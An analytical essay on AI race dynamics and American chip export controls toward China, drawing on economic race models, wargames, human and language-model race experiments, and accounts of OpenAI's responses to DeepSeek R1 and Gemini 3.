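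Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put this question at the centre of their model. Labs buy computing power at a set price and use some of it for performance (Xp) and some for safety (Xs):

performance = B × Xp^β

safety = A × Xs^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety is the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 10% risk. A and B are how productive a lab is at each task, α and β are how quickly each output grows with computing power, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' total performance. In the model's main version, any lab can cause a disaster, and if one happens, every lab loses something in addition to the prize.

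If a lab multiplies both kinds of spending by the same factor, its safety odds change by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. For example, suppose α = β = 0.5 and a lab with a 10% risk doubles both. With θ = 0.5, its odds improve by 19% and the risk falls to about 8.5%. With θ = 1.5, its odds worsen by 16% and the risk rises to about 11.7%. Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical labs adjust to each other's choices. In their model, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this by solving the model for many combinations of values, but don't claim to have proved it.

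So if denial made chips cheaper for American labs, the race among them would become safer only if θ were below α/β. Nobody knows the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues mention 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. This suggests a low θ. But getting a chatbot to refuse harmful requests is probably much easier than controlling an AI that works unsupervised for days, and θ could well rise as systems become more capable.

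Jensen and colleagues also let a government offer each lab a different price. A big enough subsidy for one lab makes the race as safe as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. But unless θ is low, safety first falls as one lab's chips become cheaper, and recovers only once the discount is very large. The large-subsidy result also assumes that labs care about performance only as a way of beating each other. Jensen and colleagues note that it wouldn't strictly hold if labs valued advanced AI for its own sake. Real labs earn money from improvements, so even one with no serious rival would have some reason to hurry.

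The effect of a subsidy also depends on which lab gets it. In one example, one of two labs is twice as productive at improving performance, and the government can halve the price of chips for either or both. When θ is high, helping the more productive lab is better than helping the weaker lab or both labs, because a wider gap puts less pressure on the leader. But at the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is better than any of these. When θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, helping the leader is worse than helping the weaker lab, because the weaker lab falls further behind and spends less on safety.

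Jensen and colleagues find that supporting the most careful lab is only sometimes the best choice. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the lab that thinks safety is hard to achieve when its rival thinks safety is much easier, but doing so can make things worse when the difference is small. The results are also mixed when "careful" means fearing a disaster more. For many parameter values in the model, it is better to help the less fearful lab, because it would give up many of its precautions if it fell behind, while the more fearful lab would give up few.

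This complicates a common argument for chip denial, that American labs are more careful than Chinese ones and should therefore have the chips. Denial is roughly a subsidy in reverse, because it raises one racer's costs. If it raises them so much that Chinese labs can't compete, the large-subsidy case is the closer comparison, and denial looks good in a race between two players. If it only sets them back, a less careful Chinese lab might respond by dropping precautions, which would matter a great deal if any lab's AI could cause the disaster. The comparison is loose because Jensen and colleagues don't directly model a penalty on one racer.

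### Where denied chips go

These results matter for denying chips to China only if American labs end up with more or cheaper chips as a result, which does not always happen. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the chips Nvidia had made for China had few other buyers, because American labs could get much better processors. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and purchase commitments, and later sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China.

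In future production, a factory running at full capacity can make more chips for other buyers if it makes fewer for China. But companies in Europe or the Gulf might outbid American labs for them, and so might an American company that doesn't train advanced models. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, also makes the chips that Google designs for itself, so Google could benefit even if it bought nothing more from Nvidia. If American labs are waiting for electricity or finished data centres, extra chips will sit unused.

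The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have made companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed it and denied that its foreign sales deprived American customers of anything. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text in December 2025. The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling the H200 chip to China. Exporters have to certify that there is enough supply for American buyers, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what the company sells in the United States.

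Both measures are based on the assumption that more chips for American companies are good, which is reasonable if the goal is a longer national lead. The effect on safety depends on how many labs get the chips. In a variation on the illustration above, America has the same pool of chips as before, held by either one lab or five equal ones, and a Chinese lab has a fifth as many. Denying the Chinese lab chips takes it out of the race completely, which is far more than real export controls have done. Its chips then either go unmade or go to the Americans.

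| | China in the race | China out, its chips unmade | China out, its chips go to American labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American lab | 19.1% | 14.5% | 13.7% |
| Five American labs | 28.1% | 27.3% | 27.5% |

Denial reduces risk by almost five percentage points with one American lab, but by less than one with five. Passing the chips on makes a single lab safer still. With five labs, it undoes part of the small gain, because five is above the critical number and the extra chips go disproportionately into speed. A different L or θ could reverse that last effect. The gap between the rows would be much harder to reverse, since it comes from the contest among the five labs.

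The extra chips are also unlikely to be divided equally among the American labs, since the labs with the most money and the longest-standing supply contracts would probably get most of them. In the Armstrong race, and in Jensen and colleagues' model when θ is high, it is safer for the leader to get the chips than for a close runner-up to get them. A rule that reserves chips for American buyers without specifying which ones lets the market decide which labs get them.

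### When the outside rival gets weaker

In all these calculations, a weaker China either lowers the risk or leaves it roughly where it was. Research on conflict inside groups suggests that a weaker China could also make American labs fight each other harder. In *Simultaneous Inter- and Intra-Group Conflicts* (2007), the economist Johannes Münster models people who belong to rival groups and divide their effort between producing things, fighting the other groups and fighting members of their own group over the proceeds. He finds a "group cohesion effect", in which people put less effort into fighting inside their group when the contest between groups becomes more decisive. He and Klaas Staal followed this up in 2011 with *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside*.

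Münster's result is about how decisive the outside contest is, which isn't quite the same as how strong the outside rival is, but a simple version of the problem extends to a weaker rival. Suppose n American labs each have a fixed amount of effort. Some of it helps America beat China, and the rest helps the lab win a larger share of the prize from other American labs. America's chance of beating China is its share of all the effort in that contest, and each lab's part of the prize is its share of the effort spent inside America. If q is China's chance of winning once everyone has adjusted, the share of effort that each lab directs at China is

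q/(q + n − 1)

With two American labs and an even chance of losing to China, each lab spends a third of its effort competing with China. If China's chance falls to 10%, each spends only 9% on China and the rest on competing with the other American lab. With five labs, the same drop in China's chance reduces the share from 11% to about 2%. A single lab has no American rival, so it spends all its effort competing with China in both cases. Treating the United States as a single racer therefore also hides this effect.

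Labs may not have to choose between competing with American rivals and competing with Chinese ones, though, because training a stronger model helps against both. The formula fits activities that affect one group of rivals more than the other. A lab can spend its lobbying budget on export controls or on rules that hurt an American competitor, and it can share what it learns about foreign hackers or keep it to itself. As China falls behind, American labs might cooperate less on these activities. But removing China from the race takes away one reason to put speed ahead of safety, and doesn't by itself add another.

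Denial could still give labs a reason to race harder by making victory more valuable, because customers who would have bought a cheaper Chinese product might buy from the American winner instead. In the example with five American labs, removing China lowers the risk from 28.1% to 27.3%, and a prize about 7% larger would bring it back to 28.1%. With one American lab, the same increase in the prize raises the risk after denial only from 14.5% to 14.8%, still well below the 19.1% with China in the race. The prize could also shrink if a government that no longer worried about China taxed or regulated the winner more heavily, and the five labs would then race a little less hard.

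## Simulations and experiments in which firms and governments race

The models so far work out what racers would do if each followed its payoffs exactly. Researchers have also run games in which people, and more recently language models, make the choices. These games offer some evidence about how a lab might behave when it is well ahead of China and level with another American lab, though they were not designed to test chip denial.

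### Companies and governments at the same table

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Researchers from Cambridge and Oxford started it as a free-form exercise and turned it into a tabletop game in 2019. It has separate players for companies and governments, which none of the formal models has. Unlike in a written scenario such as *AI 2027*, the players decide what their own sides do.

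In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) look back on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players, in at least four teams. Two teams played the US and Chinese governments, and the others played technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent.

Each turn stands for two years. A team picks up to two policy actions, from a visa programme to a naval blockade, and divides its research capacity among AI projects, including safety research. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and a facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually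 determines whether it is safe.

The findings are the three facilitators' impressions. Each facilitator listed patterns they remembered, using forms they had filled in after 17 of the 43 games as a memory aid. They then grouped their notes in a session led by the fourth author, who had run none of the games. The paper therefore mostly reports that something happened in "most games" or "a few", without counts. The facilitators had also helped design the game and decided what each action led to, so their own views of the world shaped the events they later described.

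Companies raced each other with little state involvement mainly when governments let them act freely. In most games, governments raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or partnering with them. In a large minority of games, the two governments raced each other directly. To do this, a government usually had to nationalise a company first, because the companies were better at AI research.

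When both governments intervened little, American companies were more likely than Chinese ones to reach the most advanced AI first, but they often failed to deal with its dangers. China sometimes responded with force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report in a footnote that a Chinese attack was more common when the race had narrowed to two American companies whose rivalry led them to neglect safety.

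That footnote describes the closest case in these games to an American lab that leads China but has a close American rival. In the games it describes, the national lead did not make the companies careful. This is weak evidence, because the paper doesn't report how many games had two American companies in the lead, or whether a single American company with the same lead took more care.

No team in any game delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety worries, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies told governments how much safety mattered but gave it low priority themselves. Near the end, they left safety research until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Many players worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about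 AI risk is common. Such players might be more careful than real executives. But a player on the last turn has no customers to lose and no court to face, and the game's victory conditions reward finishing first.

In the game, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, and each rolled separately for safety. One unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending, so a second careless American company added danger even when China could no longer win. A laggard in a race model can only cut its own precautions, but in quite a few games the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A longer American lead could therefore provoke an attack, a danger that the formula D/e leaves out, particularly if China sees the American leaders ignoring safety.

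Chips were also the main reason for Chinese action against Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games. This action included invading to take over the factories of the chipmaker TSMC, and it set American companies back badly. Disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI progress without stopping it, and they increased mistrust. The paper doesn't compare games with and without export controls, so it can't show whether chip denial makes an invasion more likely.

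### When governments stepped in

In these games, the single-racer model fit China much better than the United States. The people playing the Chinese government and the Chinese company spent most turns at the same table, planning together, though nobody had told them to. The American government team spent its early turns trying to persuade the American companies to join forces. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did.

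Around the middle of a game, teams tended to set up joint organisations, such as an industry body for safety research or a partnership between the American government and a company. Later, China often nationalised its company. Full nationalisation was rarer in the United States, where the government usually formed a partnership with the companies, protecting them but leaving them the final say over deployment. The facilitators concluded that cooperation usually came only from the top down, and that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, did most to solve the coordination problem.

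Some of this contrast comes from the rules. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators made the team pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge, but they regarded nationalisation as acceptable in China. Most players came from Europe and North America and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, so the unity of the Chinese side may partly reflect what Western players believe about China. Real Chinese labs also compete with each other.

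Government action didn't reliably last, either. Few games included an agreement to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly, and usually at least one team broke it. American presidential elections came every second turn, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often disrupted earlier agreements. Games often went better when players paused before anyone could build AGI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

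The companies in the game were also large and established. OpenAI was represented only by Microsoft, which the designers chose mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups were producing the best models by 2024, so the game is of little use for studying a rivalry like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two companies and a £2 prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses fixed rules rather than a facilitator's judgement, but it leaves out governments. It adapts the multi-round race that Han and colleagues modelled in 2019. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific and included 338 in their main analysis. Most of the others dropped out because they ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

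Each person played a company against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned a small amount that depended on both choices:

| Own choice | Competitor plays Safe | Competitor plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or shared them in a tie. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept its small earnings and faced no risk.

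Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each over an average race of nine rounds. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. So in the two riskier groups, both players would do much better if both always chose Safe.

Players mostly weren't more careful when the risk was higher. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

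The gap between the 10% group and the other two was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference in risk may not have caused it. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The gap is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

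The competitor's previous move mattered more. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were about level in the race and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their competitor had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect in the title, falling behind, is smaller and less certain. A player falls a full step behind only after playing Safe twice against Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by a factor of about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those in front were slightly more likely to choose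 Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, the competitor's last move raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3 (p = 0.057), and the effect of being behind isn't significant either (p = 0.064). They warn that their results on moves and positions are exploratory and don't establish causation. I think it's fairly likely that players copy a reckless rival, since people often do the same in other repeated games. Fear of falling behind is a plausible influence, but it needs a larger test.

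If people copy a reckless rival, a lab that is level with an American competitor would cut precautions when that competitor does, even if the best Chinese lab were far behind. The experiment can't show this directly because it has no third company. It also can't show whether people would compete less hard against a domestic rival than a foreign one, since every competitor was an anonymous stranger. In the Armstrong race's terms, enmity was close to 1 for everyone, because losing to a careful rival was nearly as bad for a player as suffering a setback. A setback also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm both companies and everyone else.

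The stakes were also tiny. How someone gambles £2 on a 20-minute task is weak evidence of how a board would act when it could lose a company worth hundreds of billions. The reactions of American labs to real rivals in 2025 are better evidence. The small stakes are less of a problem for the finding that the competitor's last move mattered more than the size of the risk, because all three groups played for the same prize.

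### Adding a third, fourth and fifth company

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to up to five companies. In each round, the companies divide 4 units in proportion to their speed, and each company that plays Safe pays 1 unit for precautions. With two companies, the payoffs match those in the experiment with people. When five companies all play Safe, each receives 0.8 units and pays 1, so it loses 0.2 units every round. The final prize is still 100 units, which they would have to split five ways.

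These rules make caution harder to sustain as more companies join. The table, calculated from the rules and not taken from the paper, compares a race in which everyone always plays Safe with one in which a single company always plays Unsafe.

| Companies | Payoff to each if all play Safe | Payoff to a lone Unsafe company at 60% risk | Maximum risk at which going alone stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
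| 2 | 59 | 49 | 51% |
| 3 | 36 | 46 | 69% |
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 78% |
| 5 | 18 | 44 | 83% |

With two companies, a maximum risk of 60% is enough to stop either from always playing Unsafe against a careful rival. With three or more companies, it isn't, mainly because a careful company can expect a smaller share of the prize. But Fernández Domingos and Han point out that a company can play Unsafe only once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk, so always playing Safe doesn't survive even in a two-company race with a maximum risk of 90%.

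The language models didn't follow this pattern. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models, each racing against copies of itself. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of companies. Pham and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of adding companies, because doing so also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. They had no matching races with two companies.

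The flat result is also weak evidence against the calculation in the table, because the models may not have understood the game well enough to respond to its incentives. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. But it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues didn't run this check on the two OpenAI models.

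The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the number of companies. In the two-company game, the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as a bold risk-taker instead of a very cautious one also raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could get almost any level of recklessness by choosing the model and the prompt, so these simulations are a poor guide to how reckless a real lab would be.

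A company's position had some effect in races with three to five companies. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20% of the time when in front, 30% in the middle and 33% in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described a risk-taking executive, the order reversed, and it played Unsafe 63% of the time in front and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because Unsafe moves put a company in front, so the leaders were already reckless. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

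These figures have a flaw when applied to a lab that is ahead of China and level with an American rival. Pham and colleagues count a company as a leader if it is in front or tied for first place, so they group a lab that has a comfortable lead over other companies with a lab that has no lead. In the Armstrong race, those two labs would behave very differently.

They did save the state of the race at every step, so someone could separate the two cases. A better test would be a new experiment with three companies, two starting level and the third several steps behind. Moving the third company further back would imitate chip denial. If the two leaders then played Unsafe just as often, that would support the view that a longer lead over China does not change the pressure between American labs. Telling players that the third company is foreign would also show whether people mind losing to a domestic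 rival less than losing to a foreign one.

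## How American labs reacted to DeepSeek in January 2025 and to Gemini 3 in late 2025

Two episodes from 2025 roughly provide the comparison missing from the experiments. In January a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best. In November Google overtook OpenAI with Gemini 3. If American labs worry mostly about losing to China, R1 should have hurried OpenAI more than Gemini 3 did. Comparing OpenAI's two reactions requires knowing how close each rival was to it.

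### The distance between American labs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, the first of 17 models to hold first place between then and June 2026. The median time in first place was about seven weeks, and every leader was American.

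The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, which overstates the rivalry between companies. Epoch counts each new top model, and OpenAI often replaced its own, as when GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October 2025. By Epoch's scores, first place passed from one company to another only about eight times, or roughly once every three and a half months.

Some of those changes were also tiny. Epoch counts any gain as a new leader, even one within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new test results come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A later edition of Epoch's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0. These are the scores in that table for some of the strongest models that each company had released by mid-June:

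| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

In June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a large lead over the Chinese companies. They were practically level with each other and about eight points ahead of the best Chinese model. Google and Meta were less than two points ahead of Alibaba, and xAI was behind four Chinese companies.

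These gaps roughly show how the D/e rule from the Armstrong race would apply. Claude Fable 5 came out 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro, so Anthropic trailed OpenAI by about seven weeks. If the best Chinese lab trails by about seven months, it limits the leader's safety more than Anthropic does only if Anthropic's enmity is less than about a quarter of the Chinese lab's. This calculation treats months as if they were the model's units of capability, so only the rough size of the ratio is meaningful.

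### The distance between America and China

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used a statistical method from school testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

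DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only about two months, and they differ from CAISI's mainly because of the choice of tests. On one maths exam, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. A lab can tune its models towards public tests, deliberately or not, but not towards questions it has never seen. CAISI also fixed its list of tests before it had the results, so its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

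The lag also varies among Chinese companies. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. This agrees with CAISI. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, was about level with Gemini 3 Pro, which was only six months older.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the closed models that most American labs sell. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average. Writers often treat this figure as the American lead over China because many of the best open models are Chinese, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max. It also uses a generous definition of catching up, which counts an open model as level once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six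 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the underlying problem is that new models arrive weeks or months apart and rarely have equal scores. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to match a Chinese model to the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, mostly because Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. These figures are based on public release dates. American labs often hold back their strongest models for months, and Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so the writer would add about two months. He also estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American models, which matters for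 predicting the effects of a slowdown.

In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found Chinese open models to be four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

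Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. A 3% difference in score can still represent many months of work when the best models are all close to the top of a test, as it does on CAISI's maths exam.

Rankings can also rise or fall quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index kept by the company Artificial Analysis, and ninth by September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the best Chinese model at 47 points on that index in late November and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part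 of that gap exists because Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The Tom's Hardware article suggests a lag of up to nine months, and cites stricter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against copying American models.

Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months, and all are much longer than the few weeks that separated OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026.

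### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025 and reported results on a par with OpenAI's o1, then the best publicly available model. R1 came about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1, a lag that matches the shortest in Epoch's range. But R1 never led the index. o1 held first place for 98 days, from 17 December 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, the longest stay since GPT-4's.

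Investors reacted much more strongly than one would expect from these scores. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, largely because DeepSeek appeared to have trained a strong model cheaply. DeepSeek's app also reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive for its price and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". A few days later he told Reddit users that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

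It's hard to find a release that OpenAI moved up. It launched o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would come around the end of January, and Altman had confirmed that timing three days before R1 appeared. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and it didn't say whether it had planned to launch it later. Altman may have been describing a real change of schedule or calming investors on a bad day. OpenAI was raising money in a round that closed in March at a valuation of $300 billion.

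Altman's promise doesn't necessarily mean less safety, either. If American labs hold finished models back for a couple of months, as ChinaTalk's writer estimates, a lab can release a model sooner by shortening that delay, which reduces safety only if the lab was using the time for tests. OpenAI published a system card, its report on a model's tests and risks, on the day it launched o3-mini. The card for deep research came on 25 February, about three weeks after the tool.

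OpenAI's most direct response to R1 was probably gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. After R1, Altman had conceded that OpenAI needed a different approach to open models. In July he postponed the release to run more safety tests, saying that weights can't be taken back once they are published. OpenAI therefore delayed the product most clearly linked to Chinese competition, although the risks of open weights may explain the delay better than any attitude to China.

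The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had set up several "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter chip controls. R1 doesn't seem to have taken many customers from these labs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but it fits the idea that R1 mainly changed investors' expectations.

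### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the report to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless.

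The two summaries name different rivals as the cause. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI, as the Financial Times did. TechBriefly blames competition from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, an explanation it probably added itself. The Financial Times attributed the rush to "competitive pressures", and it isn't clear whether its sources or its reporter named the companies. The Financial Times report is therefore better evidence that competition shortened the tests than evidence of which rivals were responsible.

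The timing is slight evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Google rather than DeepSeek. The model that testers were rushing to check was o3. In February Altman had said that OpenAI would not release o3 by itself, but on 4 April he announced that it would come out within weeks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place ten days earlier, while DeepSeek's R1 was more than two months old. Altman said the change was because GPT-5 was taking longer than expected to put together.

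Safety tests had also been getting shorter before DeepSeek became widely known. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, though OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google.

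Some of the evidence comes from named sources. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, said it had examined o3 in a "relatively short time". In its defence, OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster and that it had found a good balance between speed and care. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI handles severe risks. A former employee told the same newsletter that information about safety procedures was so restricted that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Testers who see only part of the process may know how long they had themselves but not how much testing OpenAI did in total.

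The new framework appeared within days of the Financial Times article. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) highlights that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Another change, which bears more directly on races, lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't add much to the overall danger. The clause applies to Chinese and American developers alike, so a careless release by xAI or Meta could trigger it even if every Chinese lab were far behind.

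The lengths of company leads and national leads help explain why a lab might give up six-month tests. The median leader keeps first place for about seven weeks, so if a model ready to take first place spent six months in testing, another American model would probably pass it long before its release. If the only rivals were Chinese and seven months behind, the same model could go through the same tests and still come out slightly ahead. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before the race began in earnest, when it had few serious rivals in either country.

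### Gemini 3 and the "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. It scored 153.4 on Epoch's index, about three points above GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time. Over the next five months OpenAI's top score rose by about two points a month, so Google's lead equalled roughly six weeks of progress. Unlike DeepSeek, Google had taken the lead. It also had search, Android phones and its own chips to help it use that lead.

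Altman publicly congratulated Google, but The Information reported that he had warned his staff of temporary economic difficulties caused by Google's progress. On 1 December he declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, according to the Wall Street Journal and The Information. He told teams to concentrate on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personal features, and to let it answer a wider range of questions. OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and moved staff between teams.

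GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. It scored 153.8, which put OpenAI narrowly back in first place after 23 days, and a more expensive version scored 154.7. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red wasn't why it came out that week. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

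The release dates in Epoch's table don't settle who was right. They give the following gaps between OpenAI's main releases:

| Release | Date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after a gap of 28 days, compared with 98 days before GPT-5.1. This may not have been a one-time rush, because the gap before GPT-5.4 was also 28 days, with no reported emergency. Either Gemini 3 pushed OpenAI onto a faster schedule that it then kept, or OpenAI was already moving to smaller, more frequent releases.

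None of these accounts describes OpenAI cutting safety tests for GPT-5.2. OpenAI published a system card on the day of release, as an update to the GPT-5 card. The employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted to improve the model, which doesn't necessarily mean making it safer. Google also published a model card for Gemini 3 on the day of release. In March, it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one and took about three weeks to produce it.

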